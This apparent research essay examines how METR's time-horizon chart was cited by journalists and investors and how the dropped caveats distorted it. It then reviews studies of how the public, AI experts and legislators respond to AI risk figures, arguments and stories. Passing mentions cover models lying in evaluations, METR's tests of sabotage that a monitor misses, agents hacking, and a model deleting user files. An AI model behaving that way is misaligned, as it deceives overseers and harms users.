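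### What each of them used it to argue

Kevin Roose's New York Times article, republished in The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), describes METR's time-horizon chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. Roose thought it might be only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart was holding up the global stock market. He compared it to a Rorschach test because optimists saw it as evidence that AGI was near, while worriers saw it as evidence that catastrophe was near. He also used it to introduce readers to the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors. METR's researchers gave him estimates ranging from less than 1% to about 10% for the chance that one would begin that year. Roose asked them because the chart was famous, but their answers are personal estimates that the time horizon cannot confirm.

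In its essay *2026*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital tells founders that AGI has arrived and names the performance of AI agents as the "one exponential curve to bet on". The essay extends METR's seven-month doubling and predicts that by 2028 agents will work "reliably" on tasks that take a human expert a day, by 2034 on tasks that take a year, and by 2037 on tasks that take a century.

The essay starts from agents that can work reliably for about 30 minutes. That is close to METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, so "reliably" may mean failing one time in five. Founders who read the essay would not learn this, or that METR's tasks are mostly software. Going from half an hour to a century of work, or about 200,000 hours, takes nearly 19 doublings. METR's longest tasks at the time took people about 30 hours, so about two-thirds of those doublings lie beyond anything it had tested.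 In his note, Kwa warns against this kind of speculation. He points out that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration.

The Atlantic's *Just How Bad Would an AI Bubble Be?* (2025) warned that the whole American economy was resting on productivity gains that seemed very far from materialising. Much of its evidence came from a different METR measure, an experiment in which software developers estimated that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. Rogé Karma, who wrote the article, changed his mind the following spring. His *So, About That AI Bubble* cites newer results in which developers worked nearly 20% faster with AI, and reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion to $30 billion in two months.

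This is perhaps the clearest case of repeated measurement changing a public argument about AI. Karma had relied on the first result, then accepted the second even though it contradicted his argument. The revenue figures might have persuaded him without the second result, and METR's second estimate has its own weakness, because some developers who depended heavily on AI refused to take part rather than risk working without it. But Karma had more reason to reconsider than a writer who had based his argument on an analogy with the railway bubble.

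Such results matter more because the debate uses so few of them. In a post written with the editor of Understanding AI, Thompson compared the argument over an AI bubble to a board game with very few usable pieces, in which people who believed in AGI would predictably play the METR study.

### Where the caveats went

Kwa has complained that people strip out the graph's caveats. The first and most basic in his note is that the time horizon measures how much human labour an AI can replace, not how long the AI can work on its own. The AI usually finishes much sooner than a person would. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week* gets this wrong. It says METR tracked how long AI systems can work before they make mistakes, and calls the result AI's growing attention span.

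Press coverage also often omits the success rate. The episode description for Bloomberg's *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* describes a chart showing that Claude Opus 4.6 "can do" a task that would take a human nearly 12 hours, but leaves out that METR expects the model to fail half of such tasks. Roose explains that the chart covers only programming and AI research and quotes Witkin's harshest criticism, but still writes of tasks that agents complete "reliably" and never gives the 50% figure.

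Writers also leave out the error bars. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, gave the newest Anthropic model a horizon of more than 14 hours, and Bloomberg's figure a month later was nearly 12. METR had revised its estimate, but a reader who saw both figures might think the model had got worse. The difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty interval of 5 to 66 hours. Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

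On the type of work, he notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. People on social media still panicked in May 2026, when METR added its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, on Marcus's blog, points out that a model that succeeds half the time at 16-hour tasks can be transformative for a researcher who checks every result, but disastrous for a company that sends the output straight to customers.

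Thompson sums up the pattern by adapting Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. When a measure becomes a meme, he writes, "it gains in popularity what it forfeits in precision". The only available comparison of audiences supports him, but it comes second-hand from a Russian summary of the Latent Space podcast episode *METR's Joel Becker on exponential Time Horizon Evals, Threat Models*. According to the summary, the hosts contrasted millions of views for the graph with 69,000 for its authors' clarifications.

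A caveat seems to spread more widely once someone has measured it. METR had said since 2025 that its tasks were better defined than real work, but few people repeated this. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported how models did on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's account, led with the finding that models lag on such tasks and put their rapid gains second. It also misreports the original graph's doubling time as four months, which is the rate for recent models. A day later, Naam published a comparison of benchmark forecasts with data from inside AI companies, under a headline that called the most important charts in AI wrong.

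### Did investors gain more than the public?

Some people who work on AI safety have concluded that the graph did more harm than good. One of them, who built a task for METR's suite, argues that AI companies and their investors profit when AI automates work, while everyone else bears the risk of catastrophe and lost jobs. Investors can respond to a forecast of growing capability by putting in more money, but members of the public who already use AI every day learn little from the graph and can do little in response. Accurate information may therefore leave the public worse off, because it helps the companies and investors more.

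The second part of the argument draws on Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder it is named after, said in 2000 that the law had become a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep to it. METR's curve may give AI companies a similar pace to match. The Star reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time-horizon scores.

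But the curve had already been rising for six years before METR drew it, so the graph cannot have caused most of the trend. Investors also had better evidence, since a fund manager who can see sales doubling in two months hardly needs a benchmark. When the hosts of Bloomberg's podcast introduced METR's chart in April 2026, they broke off to marvel at a chart of Anthropic's revenue. METR's president, Chris Painter, told them that METR does not engage much with the investment side of its work. Sequoia's essay shows that investors found the graph useful for persuading founders, but nobody has shown that it increased the amount they invested.

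The critic also concedes that governments, like companies, seem to use this kind of evidence, and that they may serve their citizens better than companies do. The example offered is weak, because a call for safeguards by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, shows that campaigners took the graph to governments but not what governments did with it. The critic's proposal to put more effort into measures that imply a course of action is more useful. A test of how easily people can monitor a model implies that companies should build models that people can monitor, whereas a time horizon of 12 hours is compatible with almost any policy, including faster development.

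### Why dramatic results travel further

The graph measures capability. Many researchers would like more attention on propensity, which is what a model is likely to do when nobody has told it to misbehave. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht argues that incentives on two sides work against these researchers.

The first is the audience, since reporters, company founders and social media users like to hear that a new model can do something frightening. Propensity is a matter of degree, and headlines can convey very few degrees. Leicht suggests that the press distinguishes at best between a model that "could" do something (more than 0% of the time), one that "can" (more than 10%) and one that "will" (more than 90%). A model that deletes a user's files in 1% of a million sessions does so 10,000 times, and at 50% it does so 500,000 times,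 but for Leicht the 1% result makes almost as good a headline. Researchers who spend months refining such an estimate therefore gain little publicity. His scheme also fits what happened to the time horizon, where a 50% success rate became simply "can".

Companies also have an incentive to publicise some alarming findings, because a finding that a model can plan a deception or break into a network implies that the model is capable, which helps its maker attract customers and investors. Companies decide which outside evaluators get access to a model and which results to feature at its release, so they can promote findings that are slightly scary and flattering. Leicht worries that evaluators will come to look like part of the companies' publicity, and that people will get used to alarming results that never delay a release.

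The same findings also tend to confirm what each side already thought. If researchers instruct a model to pursue a goal at any cost and it then lies to them, someone who fears deceptive AI will notice the lie, while a sceptic will notice the instruction. Leicht compares this to the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. He recommends that evaluators give more prominence to what models do unprompted, because critics could not then object that someone had asked the model to misbehave.

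Some people with little sympathy for the AI safety movement make a similar complaint. In a 2026 opinion piece for MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender accuse the media of amplifying companies' claims about hacking and mathematics over the summer. They write that experts who examined the claims found that the hacking was mainly due to poor security and the mathematics was less novel than it seemed. They add that talk of a "runaway model" shifts responsibility from the company to its product.

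Leicht is right about the incentives, but results can also spread without causing alarm. METR's careful experiment showing that AI tools slowed developers down spread widely because sceptics had been waiting for something like it. Like the time-horizon graph, it provided a surprising number that one side of an existing argument could use. Findings about behaviour can also attract enormous attention when the behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, as the hacking by OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Modest laboratory findings about behaviour that help neither side are probably the least likely to spread. Roose's article reflects this order of priority, with METR's work on whether models can sabotage a task without a monitor noticing placed near the end, long after the chart.

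### An asteroid at level 3

Astronomers designed the Torino scale to communicate the danger of asteroids to the public, and adopted it at a conference in Turin in 1999. The scale grades an asteroid from 0 to 10 by combining the probability that it will hit Earth with the energy it would release. Each level has a short written definition. At level 3, the asteroid has at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause localised destruction. The definition includes the caveat that new observations will most likely bring the level back to 0, and adds that the public and officials should pay attention if the encounter is less than ten years away. In 2005, to avoid needless alarm, astronomers changed the heading for levels 2 to 4 from events "meriting concern" to events meriting attention by astronomers.

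In late December 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid estimated to be between 40 and 90 metres across. A month later it reached level 3 on the Torino impact hazard scale, for a possible impact on 22 December 2032. Only Apophis, in 2004, has ranked higher. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies endorsed by the United Nations, issued a formal notice on 29 January 2025, under a rule agreed in advance that requires one when the probability of impact passes 1%. A sister group that plans missions to deflect asteroids discussed the case in Vienna in early February and decided to wait for more data. Astronomers obtained emergency time on the James Webb Space Telescope.

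News organisations around the world reported the changing odds of an impact, often calling the asteroid a "city killer". NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, fell to 1.5% the next day and was down to 0.004% by 24 February, which returned the asteroid to level 0.

This rise and fall is normal, as the European Space Agency had explained in January. At first, astronomers can only narrow an asteroid's future position to a long strip of possible points. If the strip is 100 times as long as Earth is wide, and Earth lies somewhere on it, the chance of a hit is roughly 1%. Better observations shorten the strip, so Earth takes up a larger share of it if it is still on the strip. When the strip is 33 Earth widths long, the chance is about 3%. One more observation may then shorten the strip enough to exclude Earth, and the chance drops to almost zero.

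The asteroid drew worldwide attention without hurting anyone, so a measure can attract public notice without a disaster. The asteroid's risk estimate had several advantages over a time horizon. The number in the headlines was itself the chance of harm on a known date, so reporters did not have to work out what it meant for their readers. NASA and the European Space Agency calculated the odds separately and got similar answers. No company stood to profit from a higher estimate, as an AI company might from a longer time horizon. A notice was required once the risk reached a fixed level, so nobody had to decide amid the excitement whether a warning was justified. AI has no shared scale of this kind, and no international body has a duty to notify governments when an AI measure passes an agreed level.

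AI evaluators could copy some of this, such as levels with plain instructions attached or a rule about when to issue a notice. But they have no equivalent of the physics that let astronomers calculate the probability of impact from an orbit and withdraw the alarm within a month. If an AI model passes a danger level and no catastrophe follows, some experts will say that the warning was false and others that the safeguards worked or that the harm is still to come, and no comparable observation can settle who is right.

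## How the public responds to numbers, arguments and stories

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives some people a standardised AI measure and others an informal argument, then compares what the two groups believe. A good version would need at least four groups. One could see METR's time-horizon chart with a plain explanation, another could read an essay on why advanced AI might escape human control, a third could read a news report of an AI incident, and a control group could read something unrelated. The researchers would ask everyone how likely a catastrophe is and, separately, which rules they support, then ask again a month later. They would also need to show a horizon of two hours to some people and twelve hours to others, because otherwise a change of opinion might come from the subject rather than the figure.

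Existing studies cover parts of this design. Most are survey experiments, in which researchers randomly give respondents different texts and compare their answers.

### Does the size of the number matter?

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), by Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University, came closest to testing whether people respond to a figure. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, and each group saw a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group saw no date. According to the abstract, earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job loss, and they did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The three groups combined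 were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences did not change.

People reacted a little to warnings about AI and job loss, but hardly at all to the dates in them. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that, when each forecast was considered separately, only the one for 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that respondents may have found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. That is plausible, since someone who dismisses a forecast has no reason to worry about it, but the study did not test how credible people found each date. A forecast is easier to dismiss than a test result, so a measure of what AI can already do might have more effect.

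A number can also lower concern if people expected a higher one. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the research organisation AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. It asked how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and asked again. The average initial answer was 24% and the median was 11%. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

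The argument from expert opinion did worst. A commenter on the results suggested this was because the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, which is less than half the median respondent's own estimate. Someone who started at 20% and trusts experts should lower their estimate on learning this. Each argument had about 45 readers, so the ranking could easily be due to chance, but the explanation is worth testing because it would apply to any published risk estimate.

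People hold mistaken beliefs about automation that accurate figures could correct. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Respondents estimated how many industrial robots their country had for every 1,000 workers. Only about 12% came within five of the right answer, and most guessed too high, so they would learn from the true figure that automation had gone less far than they thought. Campaigners who expect a measure to cause alarm should first find out what their audience already believes.

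### Compelling is not the same as persuasive

One of the eleven arguments in the AI Impacts poll was a dummy. It was presented like the others, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but the claim was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling argument, although it ranked third from the bottom at raising their estimates of the danger. This suggests that how compelling people find an argument is a poor guide to how much it changes their beliefs.

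The survey's format also affected people's estimates. In a first round of 40 people, counterarguments appeared below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. In later rounds without counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. People who answered on a slider changed their answers more in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to select the same point twice. Those who chose from buttons gave lower estimates from the start, possibly because buttons for "under 1%" and "1 to 5%" made low estimates seem reasonable.

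This makes the rise of 1.3 points hard to interpret. In the main round, roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. If the arguments had no effect and each of these people was equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. AI Impacts fairly calls its own poll small and scrappy, but it is still a useful warning about studies that ask people which message they like best.

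*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study of that kind. In each of 15 rounds, 1,063 Americans saw four messages from a set of 18 and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Existential risk ranked last of six themes, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. The researchers, who want to mobilise the public, conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms instead of extinction.

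Their method forces a ranking, so one theme has to come last even if all six would change people's minds. It also has no control group and doesn't measure what respondents believed afterwards. The team's focus groups complicate the finding about jobs, because people who cared deeply about losing work rarely connected it with politics and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. A message can therefore rank first without leading anyone to write to a representative.

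### From worry to policy

A study of 1,200 Americans separated these outcomes more carefully. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes the experiment, which was the basis of a master's dissertation at Oxford. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) One group read a frightening article about catastrophic AI, a second read a hopeful version that stressed efforts to reduce the danger, a third read a mixture, and a control group read no article. The frightening version raised perceived risk the most. In that group, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's.

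All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences among the three were too small to rule out chance. Johanna attributes its effect partly to readers' belief that regulation would work and to the article's greater credibility. Fear did more to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development. The article that worried people most was not clearly the best at winning support for regulation, apparently because people also need to think that the proposed policy will work.

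The study used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results, as a reader pointed out to the author. Johanna also warns that the work tested too many things without strong hypotheses. Even so, the result helps explain Menon and Zhang's finding. Readers who are told only that machines will take jobs by a certain date have no reason to think that a basic income or a limit on automation would help them.

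Battiston and colleagues tested political speech instead of news articles. In October and early November 2024, some respondents read one of three statements by a fictitious politician about automation and AI, while others went straight to the questions. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised productivity, new jobs and support for technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician warned of job losses and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with people who read no statement.

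| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

Among people who read no statement, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they would sign one of three petitions. The pessimistic statement therefore changed what people talked about much more than what they wanted done. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. The optimistic statement praised automation, so its effect on support for redistribution is hard to explain unless simply reading about the subject made people want something done.

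Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less willing to act, which may explain why parties avoid it. Their results support this for two of the three statements. The pessimistic one, which most resembles what a safety campaigner might say, increased demand for intervention without significantly reducing signatures. Stated willingness was a poor guide to action in this survey, since about 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition but only about 3% went to the website and signed. The survey offered the link only on its last screen, which probably lost some signatures, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

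About two months later, 2,991 of the respondents took a second survey. By then, the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted intervention or which policies they preferred. If the groups were of similar size, each had about 750 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two of them would be roughly five points. The survey would probably have detected the full 6.7-point effect, but it could have missed a remaining effect of two or three points. It also followed Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government, which gave people other things to think about.

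Personal demonstrations may have more effect on opinion. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anelli and others showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. Unlike a national forecast or a time horizon, the videos gave workers information about their own jobs. They affected support for a tax on automation and for AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution.

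Some critics of the AI safety movement worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this by showing headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which remained much higher. The experiments measured concern only during a survey, and they cannot show whether a parliament with limited time can deal with both kinds of harm.

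Surveys without random assignment tend to overstate how readily worry about AI leads to support for policy. *Paper Summary*, an account of research on how Americans and Dutch people respond to media items about AI extinction risk, reports widespread support for government involvement among people who were more aware of the danger. But people who already distrust technology companies may be more likely both to believe a warning and to want regulation.

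### An evening at Harvard

The largest reported shift in opinion from an informal argument comes from a public lecture. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book on superintelligent AI that he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed questions and counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Among the 89 people matched across both polls, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

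The people polled chose among seven probability ranges instead of giving an exact figure. The median rose by 20 points because it moved up one range, the smallest change possible, from 40–60% (midpoint 50%) to 60–80% (midpoint 70%). Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and six went down. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The average describes the evening's change better, because a median can jump when a few people near the middle cross a boundary.

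There was no control group, so it is unknown how much of the six-point rise was due to Soares's arguments. Random inconsistency is an unlikely explanation, since it would move about as many people down as up. The arguments may have raised the estimates, but so may the company of other worried people or a wish to agree with a speaker who had just defended a high number. Anonymous polling reduces such pressure but doesn't remove it. If more people had wanted seats than the hall could hold, the organisers could have allotted tickets by lottery and also polled the people who missed out. Comparing the two groups would have shown the effect of attending, though not of the arguments alone.

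The audience was also self-selected, so other people might not change their answers as these people did. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience's initial median of 50% was also ten times what AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, although the question put to the audience at Harvard asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. A random sample of the public might have moved more, because they had more room to, or might have rejected the whole argument.

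About 180 people attended, and 40 answered only the first poll. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second poll, the results overstate the talk's effect. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the share who moved up would be 22%, not 33%.

The effect also depended on how much people had already heard about the subject. Of the 15 who knew a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. These groups are tiny and the speaker co-wrote the study, so someone else needs to confirm the pattern, but it is what one would expect if arguments work mainly by telling people something new. The evening offers less evidence about policy. The share who strongly agreed that AI risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, but people can agree with that without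 supporting any particular law.

### When the readers are AI experts

Experts have usually heard the standard arguments before or formed opinions that compete with them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, most of them academics, and 87 continued past a short reading. The reading was one of four texts, assigned at random. Three were AI researcher Stuart Russell's summary of the fear that AI will not share human goals, Bill Joy's well-known warning about several technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, used as the control, was a WIRED magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

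Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and Aschenbrenner's scenario had much the same effect as the WIRED article. With only about 22 readers for each text, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, its results suggest that a few minutes' reading is unlikely to change many experts' minds.

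Some written comments apply directly to measures like METR's. One participant complained that the reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and added that Moore's law, extrapolated the same way, would predict transistors smaller than any possible length. Another compared the reading to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts based on counting transistors. Both objected to projecting a trend, so they might well accept METR's estimate for a current model but reject a projection of the trend to 2030. Evaluators who want to persuade sceptical engineers would therefore do better to present the estimate first.

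Field thinks scepticism about catastrophic AI risks may come partly from unfamiliarity with safety research. Most of his respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers, and some of it may arise because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

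### Statistics against stories

Researchers have compared the influence of statistics and anecdotes mostly in health and consumer decisions rather than in debates about AI. *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts*, a 2020 meta-analysis by Traci Freling and colleagues, combined many of these experiments. It found that statistics had more influence when people had little emotional stake in the matter, while anecdotes had more when the threat was severe, concerned health or affected people personally.

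AI risk is hard to classify in these terms. Extinction is as severe as a threat can be, yet many people find it too abstract to feel much about. Losing one's job to a machine is less severe but much easier to imagine. On Freling and colleagues' account, a capability score should be most persuasive to readers judging a technical matter that is remote from their own lives, and least persuasive to a worker who has just heard that a colleague was replaced by a machine.

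Stories also seem to affect people's beliefs for longer than statistics do. In an experiment for *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), the economists Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann gave people either a statistic about many reviews of a hypothetical product or a detailed account of a single review, then asked them to guess how likely another review was to be positive. After a day, the effect of statistics on people's guesses had fallen by 73%, and the effect of stories by 32%.

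Their explanation is that people could recall a story about a particular meal or bicycle when the product came up again, but had little to remind them of a percentage. Standardised measures may partly avoid this problem because evaluators repeat them. Someone who sees METR's chart with every major model release doesn't need to remember it for long. None of the AI experiments described here tested repetition, so they may understate the effect of a measure that is published regularly.

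A story doesn't always persuade people more than a factual report, even on the day they read it. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) compared a factual report on climate change with AI-written letters in the voice of a future child or another future person. Among 1,654 participants, neither kind of letter led to significantly more support for climate policies or willingness to donate than the report. The comparison doesn't show whether all the texts worked about equally well or none of them had much effect.

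More elaborate stories can make a risk feel close, but they do not reliably change policy preferences. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which some participants spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI system that used details of their own lives. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, they imagined waiting 14 months for a medical appointment because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, they imagined a cyberattack on satellites. Comparison groups either read an expert-written story on the same general subject or used the system to write about an unrelated topic.

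The personal story made both dangers feel closer to participants' own lives than the expert-written story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. A gain of that size moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile. The effect on policy attitudes was much smaller for science funding (0.16) than for satellites (0.54). Compared with irrelevant writing, the personal story had no statistically significant effect on attitudes to science funding.

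Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected satellites to have the larger effect because the subject is less polarising. They also used a longer set of policy questions in the second experiment, which may explain some of the difference. Existential AI risk may be more like satellites, in that many people have no settled view on it, though that could change as political parties take positions.

### Ranges and words

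Evaluators who publish an uncertain number may fear that showing a wide range will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, using texts on subjects such as immigration and climate change. A numerical range lowered trust only slightly. Saying in words that a figure was uncertain lowered it more, perhaps because this gives readers no idea how far off the figure might be. People's existing opinions affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

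A larger study of statistics about COVID-19 had similar results. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found with 10,519 people that giving a range might make a number seem slightly less trustworthy, but had no effect on trust in the source. The second result is probably more important for an evaluator that expects to publish many more numbers, because people who have a little less confidence in one estimate may still believe the next.

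Averages can hide strong disagreement among readers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes studies in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty or competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval on a graph confused women with less education and reduced their trust in the information. Women with more education generally wanted the interval shown.

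These results are encouraging for METR, but they don't show how readers would react to an interval as wide as its 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, whose upper bound is 13 times the lower. Readers might reasonably decide that they can learn very little from such a range. But an evaluator that leaves out the interval may lose more trust later, when it has to explain why a revised estimate is lower.

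Replacing the number with a word causes a different error. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, assigns fixed meanings to phrases such as "very likely", which means a probability of at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people to read sentences from IPCC reports and say what probability they thought each phrase conveyed. Readers tended to choose figures much too close to 50%, so they underestimated "very likely" and overestimated "very unlikely". Many did so even with the official definitions available. Budescu and colleagues later found a similar pattern in 24 countries. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numerical range beside the phrase.

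An AI company that calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" may therefore alarm people more than it intends, while an evaluator that calls a dangerous capability "very likely" may not alarm them enough. Definitions of these terms also vary. The Harvard poll defined "very likely" as 80 to 95%, so an estimate of 85% would qualify there but not in an IPCC report. Kestin and Soares avoided most of this confusion by printing the percentages next to the words.

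## How legislators and officials respond to evidence

In late 2021, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Their field experiment is the most direct test so far of whether evidence about AI interests politicians more than stories do. Some offices received a narrative, others expert information, and a control group only background on the think tank (Schiff and Schiff, 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*). Each email also stressed either technological competition or the ethics of AI. Schiff and Schiff's blog post *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* gives two of the narratives, one about growing competition between the United States and China and the other about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

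The Schiffs recorded whether offices clicked on links to further material and whether anyone registered for or attended a webinar. Narratives and expert information raised this engagement by similar amounts, 34% and 28% compared with the control group. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 control offices had responded, 134 would have responded to narratives and 128 to expert information. The ethical emails did as well as the economic ones. Narratives and expert information both drew more engagement in states with less experience of AI policy, much as the newcomers in Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience changed their views the most.

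This kind of engagement doesn't necessarily indicate support for a policy. A click may come from an assistant with a few spare minutes, and an office can attend a webinar on AI without supporting any bill. Expert information also differs from a standardised measure, because a fact sheet can summarise research without including results that can be compared across AI systems or dates. The study therefore can't show how offices would respond to a published time horizon, or to news that it had doubled. It also took place about a year before ChatGPT came out, when an email about AI policy probably had less competition for an office's attention.

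A similar experiment on another subject suggests that opening an email may not lead legislators' offices to engage further with the evidence. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, emailed 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment. The view rate was 22.8% for emails with figures for the legislator's own state and estimates of what maltreatment cost it, 18.5% for national figures without costs, and 14.8% for state figures without costs. But the cost estimates raised view rates only among Democrats, and they did not make offices more likely to click through to the policy brief or ask to consult a researcher. The differences in view rates are also uncertain. Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each version, which left 50 units to compare, and the differences were no longer statistically significant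 in their multilevel models.

Stories can also get legislators' attention without persuading them. In *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) tested messages about affordable childcare on state legislators in late 2019 and were surprised to find that narratives could reduce support for the policy. The same team had found that a narrative about fairness increased support among the general public. Winett and colleagues point out that the public tends to think about childcare as families do, whereas legislators have to consider a programme's cost, what it would displace and its political consequences. A message about AI that works in a public survey may therefore not work on legislators.

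### From a briefing to a decision

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, tested whether briefings led legislators to co-sponsor bills, an outcome much closer to a vote. In 2015 he worked as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs in an unnamed Southern state. He described the work in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, a podcast from the Niskanen Center, a think tank (Grossmann, 2022). Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of them, chosen at random. Each briefing was about one page of research on the bill, and he discussed the four with each legislator for about 15 minutes. For every 20 legislators he briefed, one more publicly co-sponsored a bill.

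Legislators in that state shared offices in pairs, so when Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016, he also looked at whether the information reached the office mates of the legislators he briefed. Pooling the two years, he estimated that a briefing affected the office mate about 60% as much as the legislator who received it. Briefing 100 legislators would then gain about five co-sponsors directly and another three through their office mates.

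Even after that, one of the bills failed. Students training to be military officers took extra courses, which used up the credits covered by a state scholarship before they graduated, and the bill would have exempted those courses. It would have helped students and the military, but it would have cost perhaps half a million dollars a year. Zelizer also warns that legislators would probably influence each other much less on contested, prominent subjects, because they already know more about them. In 2021, few legislators probably had a settled view of AI policy, as with the scholarship bill. That had changed by the autumn of 2026, when the president and the heads of AI companies were arguing about it in public.

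A related study by Christian Fong, discussed on the same podcast, suggests that evaluators should brief members of the relevant committees. Fong looked at members of the US Congress who joined a committee in the middle of a session. Colleagues who had often co-sponsored a new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times over the session on the committee's subjects. That is a small change across hundreds of votes, but these colleagues already agreed 73% of the time, which limited how much agreement could grow. Most members will never read an AI evaluation, but a few who do may influence the others.

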